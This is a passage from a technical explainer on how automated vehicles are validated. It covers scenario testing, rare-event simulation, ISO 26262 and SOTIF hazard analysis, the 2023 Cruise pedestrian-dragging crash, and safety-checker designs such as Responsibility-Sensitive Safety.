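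Keeping the test scenarios out of the training data helps, but engineers can still overestimate a version's safety if they choose it by its test score. If they run 20 versions through 1,000 tests, and each version would fail 1% of all possible scenarios, the best will typically fail only four or five tests instead of ten, assuming failures are independent. Engineers who rely on that score will think the version is about twice as good as it is. They need fresh scenarios for the final check, preferably chosen by someone else.

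### Building tests from scenarios

Scenario-based testing starts with a description in words, such as "a car cuts in from the next lane". Engineers then choose parameters, such as the speed of each car and the gap between them, and set a range for each. Each test uses one value from each range. In one test, the automated car might be travelling at 25 metres per second when a car moving 5 metres per second slower cuts in 12 metres ahead.

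The scenario descriptions come from experts, crash reports and recordings of everyday traffic. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes European projects that link scenario databases so testers can search them together. Testers run most tests in simulators, and use track and road tests to check the simulators and cover what simulation cannot represent.

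Engineers also need a way to score each run. In the cut-in example, the cars would collide in 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 seconds if neither changed speed. The lowest time to collision during a run shows how close the car came to a crash. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) favours a continuous score like this because correct driving is hard to define. A car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that was correct depends partly on whether it endangered anyone else.

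The scores become an estimate of risk once engineers weight them by how often each scenario occurs:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (encounters per mile × chance of a crash per encounter × severity)

The following figures are invented and leave out severity.

| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Crashes per simulated encounter | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle cut-in | 20,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.002 |
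| Sharp cut-in | 50 | 1 in 500 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian from behind a van | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |
| Wrong-way driver | 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 0.005 |

The car handles wrong-way drivers worst, but sharp cut-ins and hidden pedestrians account for 97% of its expected crashes, so engineers who looked only at failure rates would work on the wrong problem. The expected total also depends heavily on how often the car encounters each scenario, which is hardest to measure for the rarest ones. The total leaves out any scenario missing from the table, however deadly it is.

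Even the listed scenarios have too many versions to test fully. A scenario with ten parameters and ten values for each has 10 billion versions, and a simulator that ran a million a day would take 27 years to run them all. Testers therefore run only a sample, and assume that a car that copes with gaps of 10 and 12 metres also copes with 11. Betschinske and colleagues report that this assumption does not always hold.

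### Finding faults and reducing risk

Staged tests often find more faults than ordinary driving, but finding more faults does not always make the car safer. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those faults may help less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

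Their model compares random testing with testing by category. If a fault affects one in 10,000 encounters on the road, 1,000 tests drawn at random, as in ordinary driving, have a 10% chance of finding it. Testers could instead divide the 1,000 tests equally among ten categories of encounter, only one of which contains the fault. If that category makes up 1% of driving, the fault affects one in 100 of its encounters, and 100 tests have a 63% chance of finding it. If the category makes up half of driving, the fault affects only one in 5,000 of its encounters, and the chance falls to 2%.

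Scenario testing is better at finding faults concentrated in rare situations, while random driving is better at finding faults spread thinly across common ones, so a developer needs both. The model also assumes that every repair works and introduces no new faults, which makes both methods look more effective than they are.

### Concentrating the danger

*From the Lab to the Street* (Zhao and Peng, 2017) describes a University of Michigan method that aims to match the efficiency of staged tests without losing the link to real crash rates. The researchers took recordings of more than 25 million miles of ordinary driving and kept the encounters that could matter for safety. They modelled the human drivers' behaviour as probabilities, made the dangerous behaviour more frequent in simulation, and then corrected the results for the added danger. They reported that 1,000 test miles could stand in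 for 300,000 to 100 million ordinary miles, but they had tried the method only on following another car and reacting to one that cuts in.

The correction is called importance sampling. Suppose drivers ahead brake hard in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Hard braking is then 10,000 times too common, so each resulting crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce five crashes, the estimated rate is 5 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one crash per 2 million encounters. Without the added hard braking, engineers would need about 10 million encounters to see five crashes.

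The sped-up result still depends on the original estimate of one in 100,000. If real drivers brake hard ten times as often as that, the true crash rate is ten times the estimated rate, and more simulations will not reveal the mistake.

Complicated traffic adds a problem that Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, blame for much of the slow progress in the field. To train a network, developers repeatedly estimate which way to adjust its numbers by averaging over many examples. If only a fraction ρ of the examples involve danger, the rest contribute noise and no information about safety. Under a simplifying assumption about the noise, Liu and Feng prove that

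variance using all examples ≥ (variance using dangerous examples only) / ρ

When one example in a million is dangerous, developers who use all the data need at least a million times as many examples to reach the same precision as they would using only the dangerous ones. They can avoid this by dropping uneventful examples, but first they have to identify which examples matter. The network must be trained on near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show how a car can escape a dangerous situation.

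In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to test an automated vehicle by controlling the simulated cars around it. Most of this traffic behaves normally, but at chosen moments the network makes one car perform a hostile maneuver. In one comparison, the researchers discarded 99.3% of the data by training only on critical moments, and the network learned to cause crashes, which ordinary training had failed to teach it.

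The researchers then measured the crash rate of a simulated vehicle on a two-lane highway in 400-metre tests. To estimate the rate to within 30%, they needed 190 million tests (47 million miles) in normal traffic but only 91,000 tests (about 23,000 miles) in hostile traffic. The vehicle crashed 20,000 times as often in the hostile traffic, but after weighting, the two estimates agreed. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while its software reacted to simulated traffic.

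This is a large gain, but the normal traffic was a simulation built from recordings of human drivers. The highway experiment shows that a short hostile simulation can produce the same result as a very long ordinary one. Whether that result holds for a real highway depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are. The hostile cars could only change speed or lane, so no number of such tests would have exposed the problem with yellow raincoats.

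### How wrong is the simulator?

Simulated drivers may be unreliable in the rare situations that lead to collisions. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that current models often fail to reproduce real collision rates, even after being fitted to real data. They attribute this to a poor representation of rare behaviour, and propose a formula with one or two parameters that describes it better. Simulated sensors are another weak point, and Betschinske and colleagues note that small errors in a model can grow into large errors in the result.

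Engineers can measure a simulator's error by running comparable scenarios on the road. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.3%). They want 95% confidence that the road and simulator near-miss rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but they reach only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, and they reach 95% only after improving the simulator.

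They then run 50,000 more simulations, which put the near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. The simulator could be off by two percentage points in either direction, so the range for the real road is 0.7% to 5.0%, with 90% confidence. The original 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower range, about 2.1% to 4.7%, at the same confidence. The extra simulations do not narrow the range because the remaining uncertainty comes from the simulator's error, which only a closer comparison with the road can reduce.

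The example uses near misses because they are common enough to compare. Checking a simulated death rate this way would take hundreds of millions of road miles, which simulation is supposed to make unnecessary. A simulator can also produce the right total while showing some failures that would not happen on the road and missing others that would. Zhao and colleagues consider the missed failures far worse, since a false one mostly wastes engineers' time.

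Another approach gets more information from ordinary driving by fitting a curve to how close a car comes to crashing and extending it to actual crashes. Hydrologists estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels in much the same way. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies in which the estimates matched traffic statistics and required far less driving than waiting for crashes. But the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness, and the method could miss a type of crash that happens without near misses beforehand.

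### No proof that the list is complete

Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios virtually infinite. Developers therefore measure coverage, such as the share of known scenario types or of weather and road combinations that they have tested. Betschinske and colleagues could not find a published threshold for how much coverage is enough. Zhao and colleagues point out that even full coverage would leave the remaining risk unknown, because coverage does not measure how often the car will crash.

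Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental reviewed ten ways to reduce the road driving needed for validation. They found several promising, but none that could replace road driving entirely. Scenario testing itself depends on road data to find scenarios and to check that the collected scenarios are representative.

### What would show that generated scenarios help

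Developers reply that they no longer depend on the situations their fleets happen to encounter. Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, says that precise insights from road tests and simulation increasingly matter more than a large fleet, and can prepare a truck for situations that occur once in a lifetime of driving. It also estimates how often its trucks will have collisions of each severity, and which scenarios contribute most.

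Language models can now write the scenarios too. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use one model to write scenarios from a description of an autonomous system, its requirements and its surroundings, and a second model to criticise each scenario. The revised scenario runs in a simulator, and the results guide the next batch, which either varies a failure or explores something new. The researchers report finding more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods did. The method is designed for autonomous systems in general and runs on a laptop.

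Language models partly answer Koopman's 2018 objection that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Many edge cases are combinations of ordinary things, and a language model can propose combinations that would not occur to the engineers. Learned simulators, networks trained on recordings to generate traffic and sensor data, can also turn one recorded drive into many variations. But if the simulator and the driving software learn from the same recordings, they may have the same gaps. A count of new edge cases also does not show how many of them matter on the road.

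A better test would be to freeze the scenario library, then let the fleet drive another 10 million miles. Independent assessors would check how many of the surprises the fleet met were already in the library. If it contained 900 of 1,000, and a library built only from road recordings contained 500, the generated scenarios would have widened coverage.

Developers could also test this approach on past incidents. A generator trained only on data from before 2026 should produce a flooded high-speed road and a police officer who disappears behind crossing traffic. The simulated car, running the software of the time, should make the same mistakes Waymo's cars made in those situations.

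A developer could test a simulator by publishing the rates of hard braking, near misses and minor crashes it predicts for each software release, then comparing them with the rates later recorded on the road. Accurate predictions over several releases, including one that turned out worse than its predecessor, would be good evidence that the simulator is reliable. A match with results the developers already had when they tuned the simulator would be much weaker evidence.

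## Finding the hazards and setting safety requirements

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm in some situation. Hazard analysis is the procedure for finding hazards and turning them into requirements that engineers can implement and check. Analysts start with something the car does, such as steering or pulling over, and work out how it could hurt someone. This way they can find some dangers without imagining the exact traffic that leads to them, whereas scenario testers start with a traffic situation and see whether the car fails in it.

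### From a function to a requirement

To find the hazards in a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, analysts first describe what the system should do and within what limits, without specifying how the hardware and software will do it. Then they list what it could do wrong. One common technique is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they apply a set of guide words to each function. The system might steer too much, too little, too late, the wrong way or not at all.

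Next, the analysts pair each error with driving situations. Losing the steering in an empty car park is a nuisance, but on a fast bend it can send the car into oncoming traffic. For each dangerous pair, the analysts rate the risk and set a safety goal, such as "the car must not leave its lane unintentionally". Engineers break the goal down into requirements for particular parts. For instance, the steering controller must detect a failed sensor within a tenth of a second. Finally, the engineers link every requirement to the part that fulfils it and to a test or analysis that checks it. A reviewer can then start from any hazard and find out what is supposed to prevent it.

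Even a narrow function needs many safety requirements. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) identified five safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional requirements. A robotaxi has many more functions, and Schildbach (2018) warns in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the number of requirements for an automated vehicle explodes and may even become infinite.

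### Rating malfunctions under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Analysts rate each dangerous combination of malfunction and situation on three scales, which Automotive IQ's *Car safety* describes roughly as follows.

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
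| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Most drivers could prevent injury |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the parts involved. Schildbach explains that analysts can find the level by adding the ratings, provided none of them is zero:

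S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B, and 7 gives ASIL A

A total of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management.

For hardware, ASIL D sets a target of at most one random failure per 100 million hours, or about 2.5 billion miles at 25 mph. ASIL B and C allow ten times as many. Software errors come from bad requirements or bad code rather than random failures, so the ASIL mostly governs how carefully people write and review software.

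### Controllability without a driver

Suppose the lane-keeping system stops steering on a fast bend. The result could be fatal (S3), and cars take bends all the time (E4). If an attentive driver has both hands on the wheel, correcting the car is simple (C1), so the three ratings add up to 8, which is ASIL B. In a robotaxi nobody can correct it (C3), so the same failure scores 10, which is ASIL D. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 for automated vehicles in general.

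The higher level then spreads to other parts, because each requirement inherits the highest level of any goal it serves. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that these include parts carried over from an ordinary car. Cruise, for example, built its robotaxis on the Chevrolet Bolt. Engineers need to analyse such parts again, since the original design could rely on a driver.

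ISO 26262 also largely assumes that a car is safe once a faulty function switches off. That assumption holds for lane keeping with a driver present, but an ADS that switches off in traffic leaves nobody driving.

Rating everything C3 is cautious, but the rating then no longer distinguishes cars that can bring themselves to a safe stop from cars that cannot. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose two measures to address this. Transferability is the car's ability to hand over control from its main driving software to a fallback in time, without creating a new danger. Predictability is how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do.

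They rate transferability from T0 (best) to T3, and compare the rating the design is meant to achieve with the one the evidence supports in a particular scene. A truck designed to pull onto the shoulder might be rated T1 in general but only T2 where roadworks block the shoulder and it has to stop in its lane. The company would then have to qualify its claim, gather more evidence or keep the truck off such roads.

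This would make promises about fallbacks easier to check. But if engineers used a good transferability rating to lower the integrity level of the main software, safety would depend heavily on the fallback, which would then need a high integrity level. Shinde and colleagues offer the ratings as a supplement for standards bodies to consider, and the thresholds between ratings still need calibrating.

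### Harm without a malfunction

A car can also hurt someone while every part works as designed. ISO 21448 covers this under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Koopman and Widen explain that the danger starts with a weakness, which may be a gap in the requirements or a limit of the technology, such as a sensor's range. A triggering condition then turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. In May 2026, for example, a Waymo car drove on against a police officer's signal. The weakness was that the software did not reliably remember the command, and the triggering condition was the traffic that hid the officer.

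The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A pedestrian waits at a crossing and the car gives way | A street parade that nobody considered, but for which the car would wait |
| Hazardous | Low sun hides a traffic light, and engineers are working on a remedy | People in yellow raincoats, before anyone noticed that the software missed them |

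Developers analyse and test to discover unknown hazardous situations, then change the design or restrict the ODD to deal with them. They repeat this until they judge the remaining risk reasonable. It is hard to judge how many unknown hazardous situations remain, which is the long-tail problem again. Koopman and Widen note that the standard assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment.

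### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The consultancy Exponent reconstructed what followed in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timings with other details from the investigation.

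| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has accelerated to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
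| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her along the road |
| 8.8 | It stops again, about 20 feet further on |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The robotaxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before its own impact, its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan struck the woman, the software classified her correctly only some of the time. The robotaxi eventually braked because something was in the road ahead.

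At the moment of impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over rather than making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made the software reject that position as a stopping place. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. The car stopped because its wheels were slipping. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

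Judging by Exponent's own figures, the robotaxi would probably have stopped in time if its software had reacted to the first collision, although Exponent concluded that it might still have hit the woman. When the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph and was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. With a half-second response and the braking rate assumed earlier for the woman behind the van, it would have stopped within 9 metres. But it would have had to brake for a crash in the next lane, and its software had no provision for that.

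Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. But it said that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Deriving the missing requirement

Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so ISO 21448 fits the case better than a search for broken parts. The technology could not reliably track a person at the bumper, and the design allowed the car to move while the pedestrian's position was uncertain. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the triggering condition as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, says it is unclear whether Cruise had identified the risk and accepted it or had never tracked it.

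System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits such cases because analysts look for unsafe commands, whether or not anything is broken. They map which parts of the system give commands and what information those parts receive, then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. Here the command is to pull over after a collision.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it when the car needs to move | The car stays on a railway crossing after a minor bump |
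| The software gives it when moving causes harm | The car pulls over with a person underneath |
| The software gives it too early or too late | The car moves before a remote assistant has seen the crash |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The car keeps pulling over although its wheels are slipping on an obstruction |

The analysts then look for reasons the software might give each unsafe command. It might have the wrong position for the person, a faulty map, or no information about what is under the car, and all three applied in San Francisco.

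According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the events of that night an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was hard to foresee, but an analyst working through this table only needs to consider that a car that has just hit someone may have that person underneath it. The analyst doesn't have to predict that a Nissan would be involved or that a woman would be thrown across a lane. This is much easier to see in hindsight. A fair test of STPA would give analysts a description of a system from before its crashes and count how many of the causes they found.

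The safety goal is that the car must not further injure someone it has hit. A requirement that serves this goal is that the car must not move after an impact until the area under it is known to be clear. Koopman draws nearly the same lesson, adding that the position of every nearby pedestrian should be unambiguous.

The words "known to be clear" require the car to stay still when the software is uncertain. If the requirement were "do not move if the software detects a person under the vehicle", the Cruise car would have complied with it while dragging the pedestrian, since its software had not identified anyone there.

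Engineers would then trace the requirement to parts of the design and to checks, for example like this.

| Detailed requirement | Part of the design | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the brakes on after any impact, wherever the software places it | Collision software and brake controller | Track tests that strike dummies at the front, at the side and low down |
| Release the brakes only when a sensor or a person has confirmed that the space is clear | Sensor under the car, or camera views for a remote assistant | Trials with a whole dummy, a single limb and nothing under the car |
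| Treat unexplained wheel slip as a possible trapped person | Wheel-speed software | Low-speed trials with a weighted dummy |
| Send remote staff video of the whole event | Cameras and data link | Drills, including some with a lost connection |

Staying still can also cause harm, as the railway crossing shows. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately because they had been criticized for blocking streets. The requirement therefore needs a safe exception, such as letting the car move when an emergency responder at the scene has checked underneath it and asks for it to move.

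Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the update would have kept the car where it was. The update addressed the dragging but not the robotaxi's acceleration towards a woman in a crosswalk, a separate hazard that needs its own safety goal. NHTSA was investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

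### Rare cases and low ratings

If analysts had rated this hazard under ISO 26262 before the crash, they would have given it the highest severity rating (S3), because dragging can kill a person, and the worst controllability rating (C3), because neither the victim nor anyone in the car can prevent it. But people are very rarely underneath a car, so the analysts would probably have chosen E1 for exposure. These ratings add up to 7, which gives ASIL A, the lowest integrity level. If they had considered the situation unlikely enough for E0, the hazard would have received no integrity level.

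Taking exposure into account makes sense because engineers have limited time and usually prevent more harm by working on dangers that arise every day. But an event that is rare for one car may be common for a fleet. Cruise estimated that its defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 800 years to cover 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in March 2026, covers 10 million in two and a half weeks and 100 million in about six months. With Cruise's defect, that fleet would have about 2 to 20 such collisions a year.

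ASIL D is much stricter than ASIL A. ISO 26262 sometimes lets a company rely on a component's record in the field instead of following the full development process. According to Schildbach, the component must then have had no more than one incident per million hours for ASIL A, or one per billion for ASIL D. At 25 mph, Cruise's estimate is equivalent to one collision every 0.4 to 4 million hours. That rate might have met the ASIL A limit, but it is at least 250 times the ASIL D limit.

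The exposure rating also depends on how narrowly analysts describe the situation. It is extremely rare for a pedestrian thrown from another car to be lying in front of the bumper. It is less rare for the car to have just hit something that may be a person, and this calls for the same response. Analysts should rate the broader situation, because dividing it into fifty narrow ones can give each a low rating without making anyone safer.

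Koopman argues more generally that serious harm on the road is always rare, so rarity alone does not make a risk acceptable. The safety goal still applies even when its integrity level is low, and keeping a car still after a crash costs little.

### What learned software leaves untraceable

Engineers can find the few lines of code that implement a requirement to hold the brakes on after an impact. They can't do this for a requirement to recognise a person's legs beside the rear wheel, because that task falls to a trained network, which has only training images in place of written requirements. Koopman suspects that Cruise's training data had no images of legs protruding from under a car. A reviewer would notice such a gap only if they thought to look for it.

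This means engineers cannot trace a hazard through to a check in the parts of the system that matter most for avoiding people. They can still test the network, but Schildbach says it is difficult to verify that learned software meets a safety goal set in advance.

Hazard analysts can overlook things, just as test designers can. Having two teams work separately makes it possible to estimate how many hazards they have missed. Suppose one team finds 60 hazards, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all hazards, which suggests a total of 100. Together the teams found 80, so about 20 are missing. If both teams tend to overlook the same hazards, as engineers with similar training may, the number missing is higher.

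McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

### Starting from behaviour

One proposal is to analyse the car's behaviour before considering what causes it. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that much of the trouble people attribute to machine learning comes from the open world. If nobody has specified how a car should treat a blind spot, hand-written software will get it wrong too. The planning software disregarded a collision between the Nissan and the woman, which looks like the result of a similar gap in the specification.

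Their worked example is nearly the same as the case of the woman behind the van. The dangerous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with pedestrians. Analysts can identify both without knowing whether the cause would be a broken sensor, a weak network or a missing requirement.

The engineers then look for causes. In the example, the specification never mentioned hidden areas that might contain people. The engineers add such areas to the car's model of its surroundings, and add "responding to occluded vulnerable road users" to the list of things the car must be able to do. From this they derive a written requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas, so that the learned component can be traced back to it.

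This is an improvement because a reviewer can check whether the labels exist and why they are needed. It also avoids arguments about whether the Cruise crash counts as a malfunction, since dragging someone is dangerous behaviour either way. But the example is hypothetical, and Nolte and colleagues describe their approach as a starting point. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, requires developers to connect requirements for the whole car with those for its AI components, but Nolte and colleagues say it gives no specific method.

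The hard part is deciding how well the network must perform. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 5% of camera frames, and the car has ten frames in which to notice a pedestrian and brake. If the misses are independent, the detector will miss her in all ten frames about once in 10 trillion encounters. If it instead misses the same 5% of people in every frame, perhaps because of what they are wearing, the car will fail to brake for one person in 20. Both detectors would meet a requirement for 95% accuracy.

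Until researchers find a reliable way to connect such scores to harm, engineers can assign some of the safety requirements to conventional software instead, such as the rule that slows the car beside parked vans.

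## Designing the vehicle to stay safe when its driving software is wrong

A small program, separate from the driving network, can enforce the rule about parked vans by comparing each planned speed with a limit and overriding any plan that exceeds it. The program still depends on the vehicle detecting the van.

### A planner and a checker

In the general design that Koopman and Wagner describe, a complicated planner, usually built with machine learning, drives the car, and a much simpler checker vetoes any action outside a set of safe limits. They assign every safety requirement to the checker, which is written as conventional software. If the planner malfunctions, the car may stop or drive badly, but it should not become dangerous. They report significant success with this approach, for example in shutting down an unmanned vehicle that went too fast.

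Shutting down is a crude response in traffic, so some designs switch to a backup instead. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) analyses one such design, the simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches from the complex driving software to a simple controller whenever a safety condition fails. The module switches back once the condition holds again with some margin. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that NVIDIA runs an end-to-end network alongside a "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The software in that car only assists a human driver.

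Waymo's checker itself uses AI. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that compares every path the driving software proposes with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the model that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, both the path and the signals may be wrong, though it is unclear how heavily the checker relies on those signals. An AI-based checker can presumably handle subtler rules than a conventional one, but it is harder to review.

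### A rule that software can check

A checker needs rules more precise than "keep a safe distance." Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such rules under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving automation. They started from the legal duty to take reasonable care and turned five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS mainly breaks safety down into conditions that can be checked, rather than specifying how to drive.

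For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the two cars | to be found |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Time the rear car takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
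| b_r | Braking that the rear car will at least achieve | 4 m/s² |
| b_f | Hardest the front car might brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. With the example values, the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is two seconds of driving.

The proof starts with a car at a safe distance, which can get too close only after the gap shrinks to d. From that moment, the car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula makes d just large enough for this response, so the car never hits the one in front. In heavy traffic, the checker calculates a separate limit for each nearby car and applies the strictest.

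### What the rule takes for granted

The guarantee depends on how other people drive. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap is 45 metres, and a car following at 40 metres could hit it. Assuming that the front car might stop instantly would increase the gap to 65 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that driving like this would disrupt normal traffic. They want regulators to help set these values, which determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but it can't stop other people from crashing into the car.

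How hard the car itself can brake is also uncertain. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists worn or overheated brakes, bald tyres, downhill slopes and bends, where tyres use some of their grip to turn. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car still has good grip, the safe gap grows to 95 metres. A car that always allowed for this would be safe, but few people would want to use it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as dry flat roads and icy hills, each with its own limits. Safety then depends on the car correctly identifying its region, which it cannot do with certainty.

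Koopman and colleagues also found crashes that the formula misses. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² but the front car at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car would come to rest well behind the front one. But the rear car gains about 1.9 metres on the front car before it starts to fall back, so if it began one metre behind, it would hit the front car while both were still moving. The original proof assumed that the rear car has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues add a term for when it has the stronger ones.

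The biggest assumption is that the measurements are right. If the front car is doing 18 m/s when the sensors report 20, the safe gap is almost 5 metres longer than the checker calculates. If the perception software misses an object altogether, the checker has nothing to calculate. The checker might also have been little help in the Cruise crash of October 2023, because it assesses each road user only in relation to its own car.

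### Why two channels may be little better than one

Engineers also protect against failures by duplicating important parts. Suppose a car has two separate channels for detecting obstacles, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as low sun or a shared power supply. The chance of losing both in a given hour is then

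0.05 × 1/10,000 + (0.95 × 1/10,000)² ≈ 1/200,000

The shared causes make a double failure 500 times as likely. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, a double failure would happen about once a week instead of once every nine years.

Making each channel ten times as reliable would reduce double failures only tenfold, rather than a hundredfold, if 5% of each channel's failures still had a cause shared with the other. A third channel would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too. Engineers gain more by making the channels different, for example by using radar in one and cameras in the other, with separate power supplies and separately written software. Two networks trained on the same recordings may both miss people in yellow raincoats, even if they run on separate computers.

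Nobody knows what percentage of failures a robotaxi's planner and checker share. If both use the same list of detected objects, the percentage could be far above 5% for perception failures.

### Reaching a safe stop

When a car cannot continue its trip safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as parked at the kerb. A separate backup system can bring it there if the main one fails. Koopman and Wagner point out that the backup can be much simpler and cheaper than the main system, because it only has to work for the few seconds it takes to pull over or stop in the lane.

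A backup that fails once in 10,000 hours has about a one in 3.6 million chance of failing during a particular ten-second stop. But it might already be broken when the car needs it. If mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, and nothing reveals a fault in between, the chance that it is already broken averages about one in 20. Testing it after every ten hours of driving reduces this to one in 2,000. So the car should test its backup often, and should not start a trip if the backup has failed.

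SAE International's standard on automation levels also doesn't specify how safe a stopped vehicle must be to count as being in a minimal risk condition. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants it to set a minimum. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, is arguably at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

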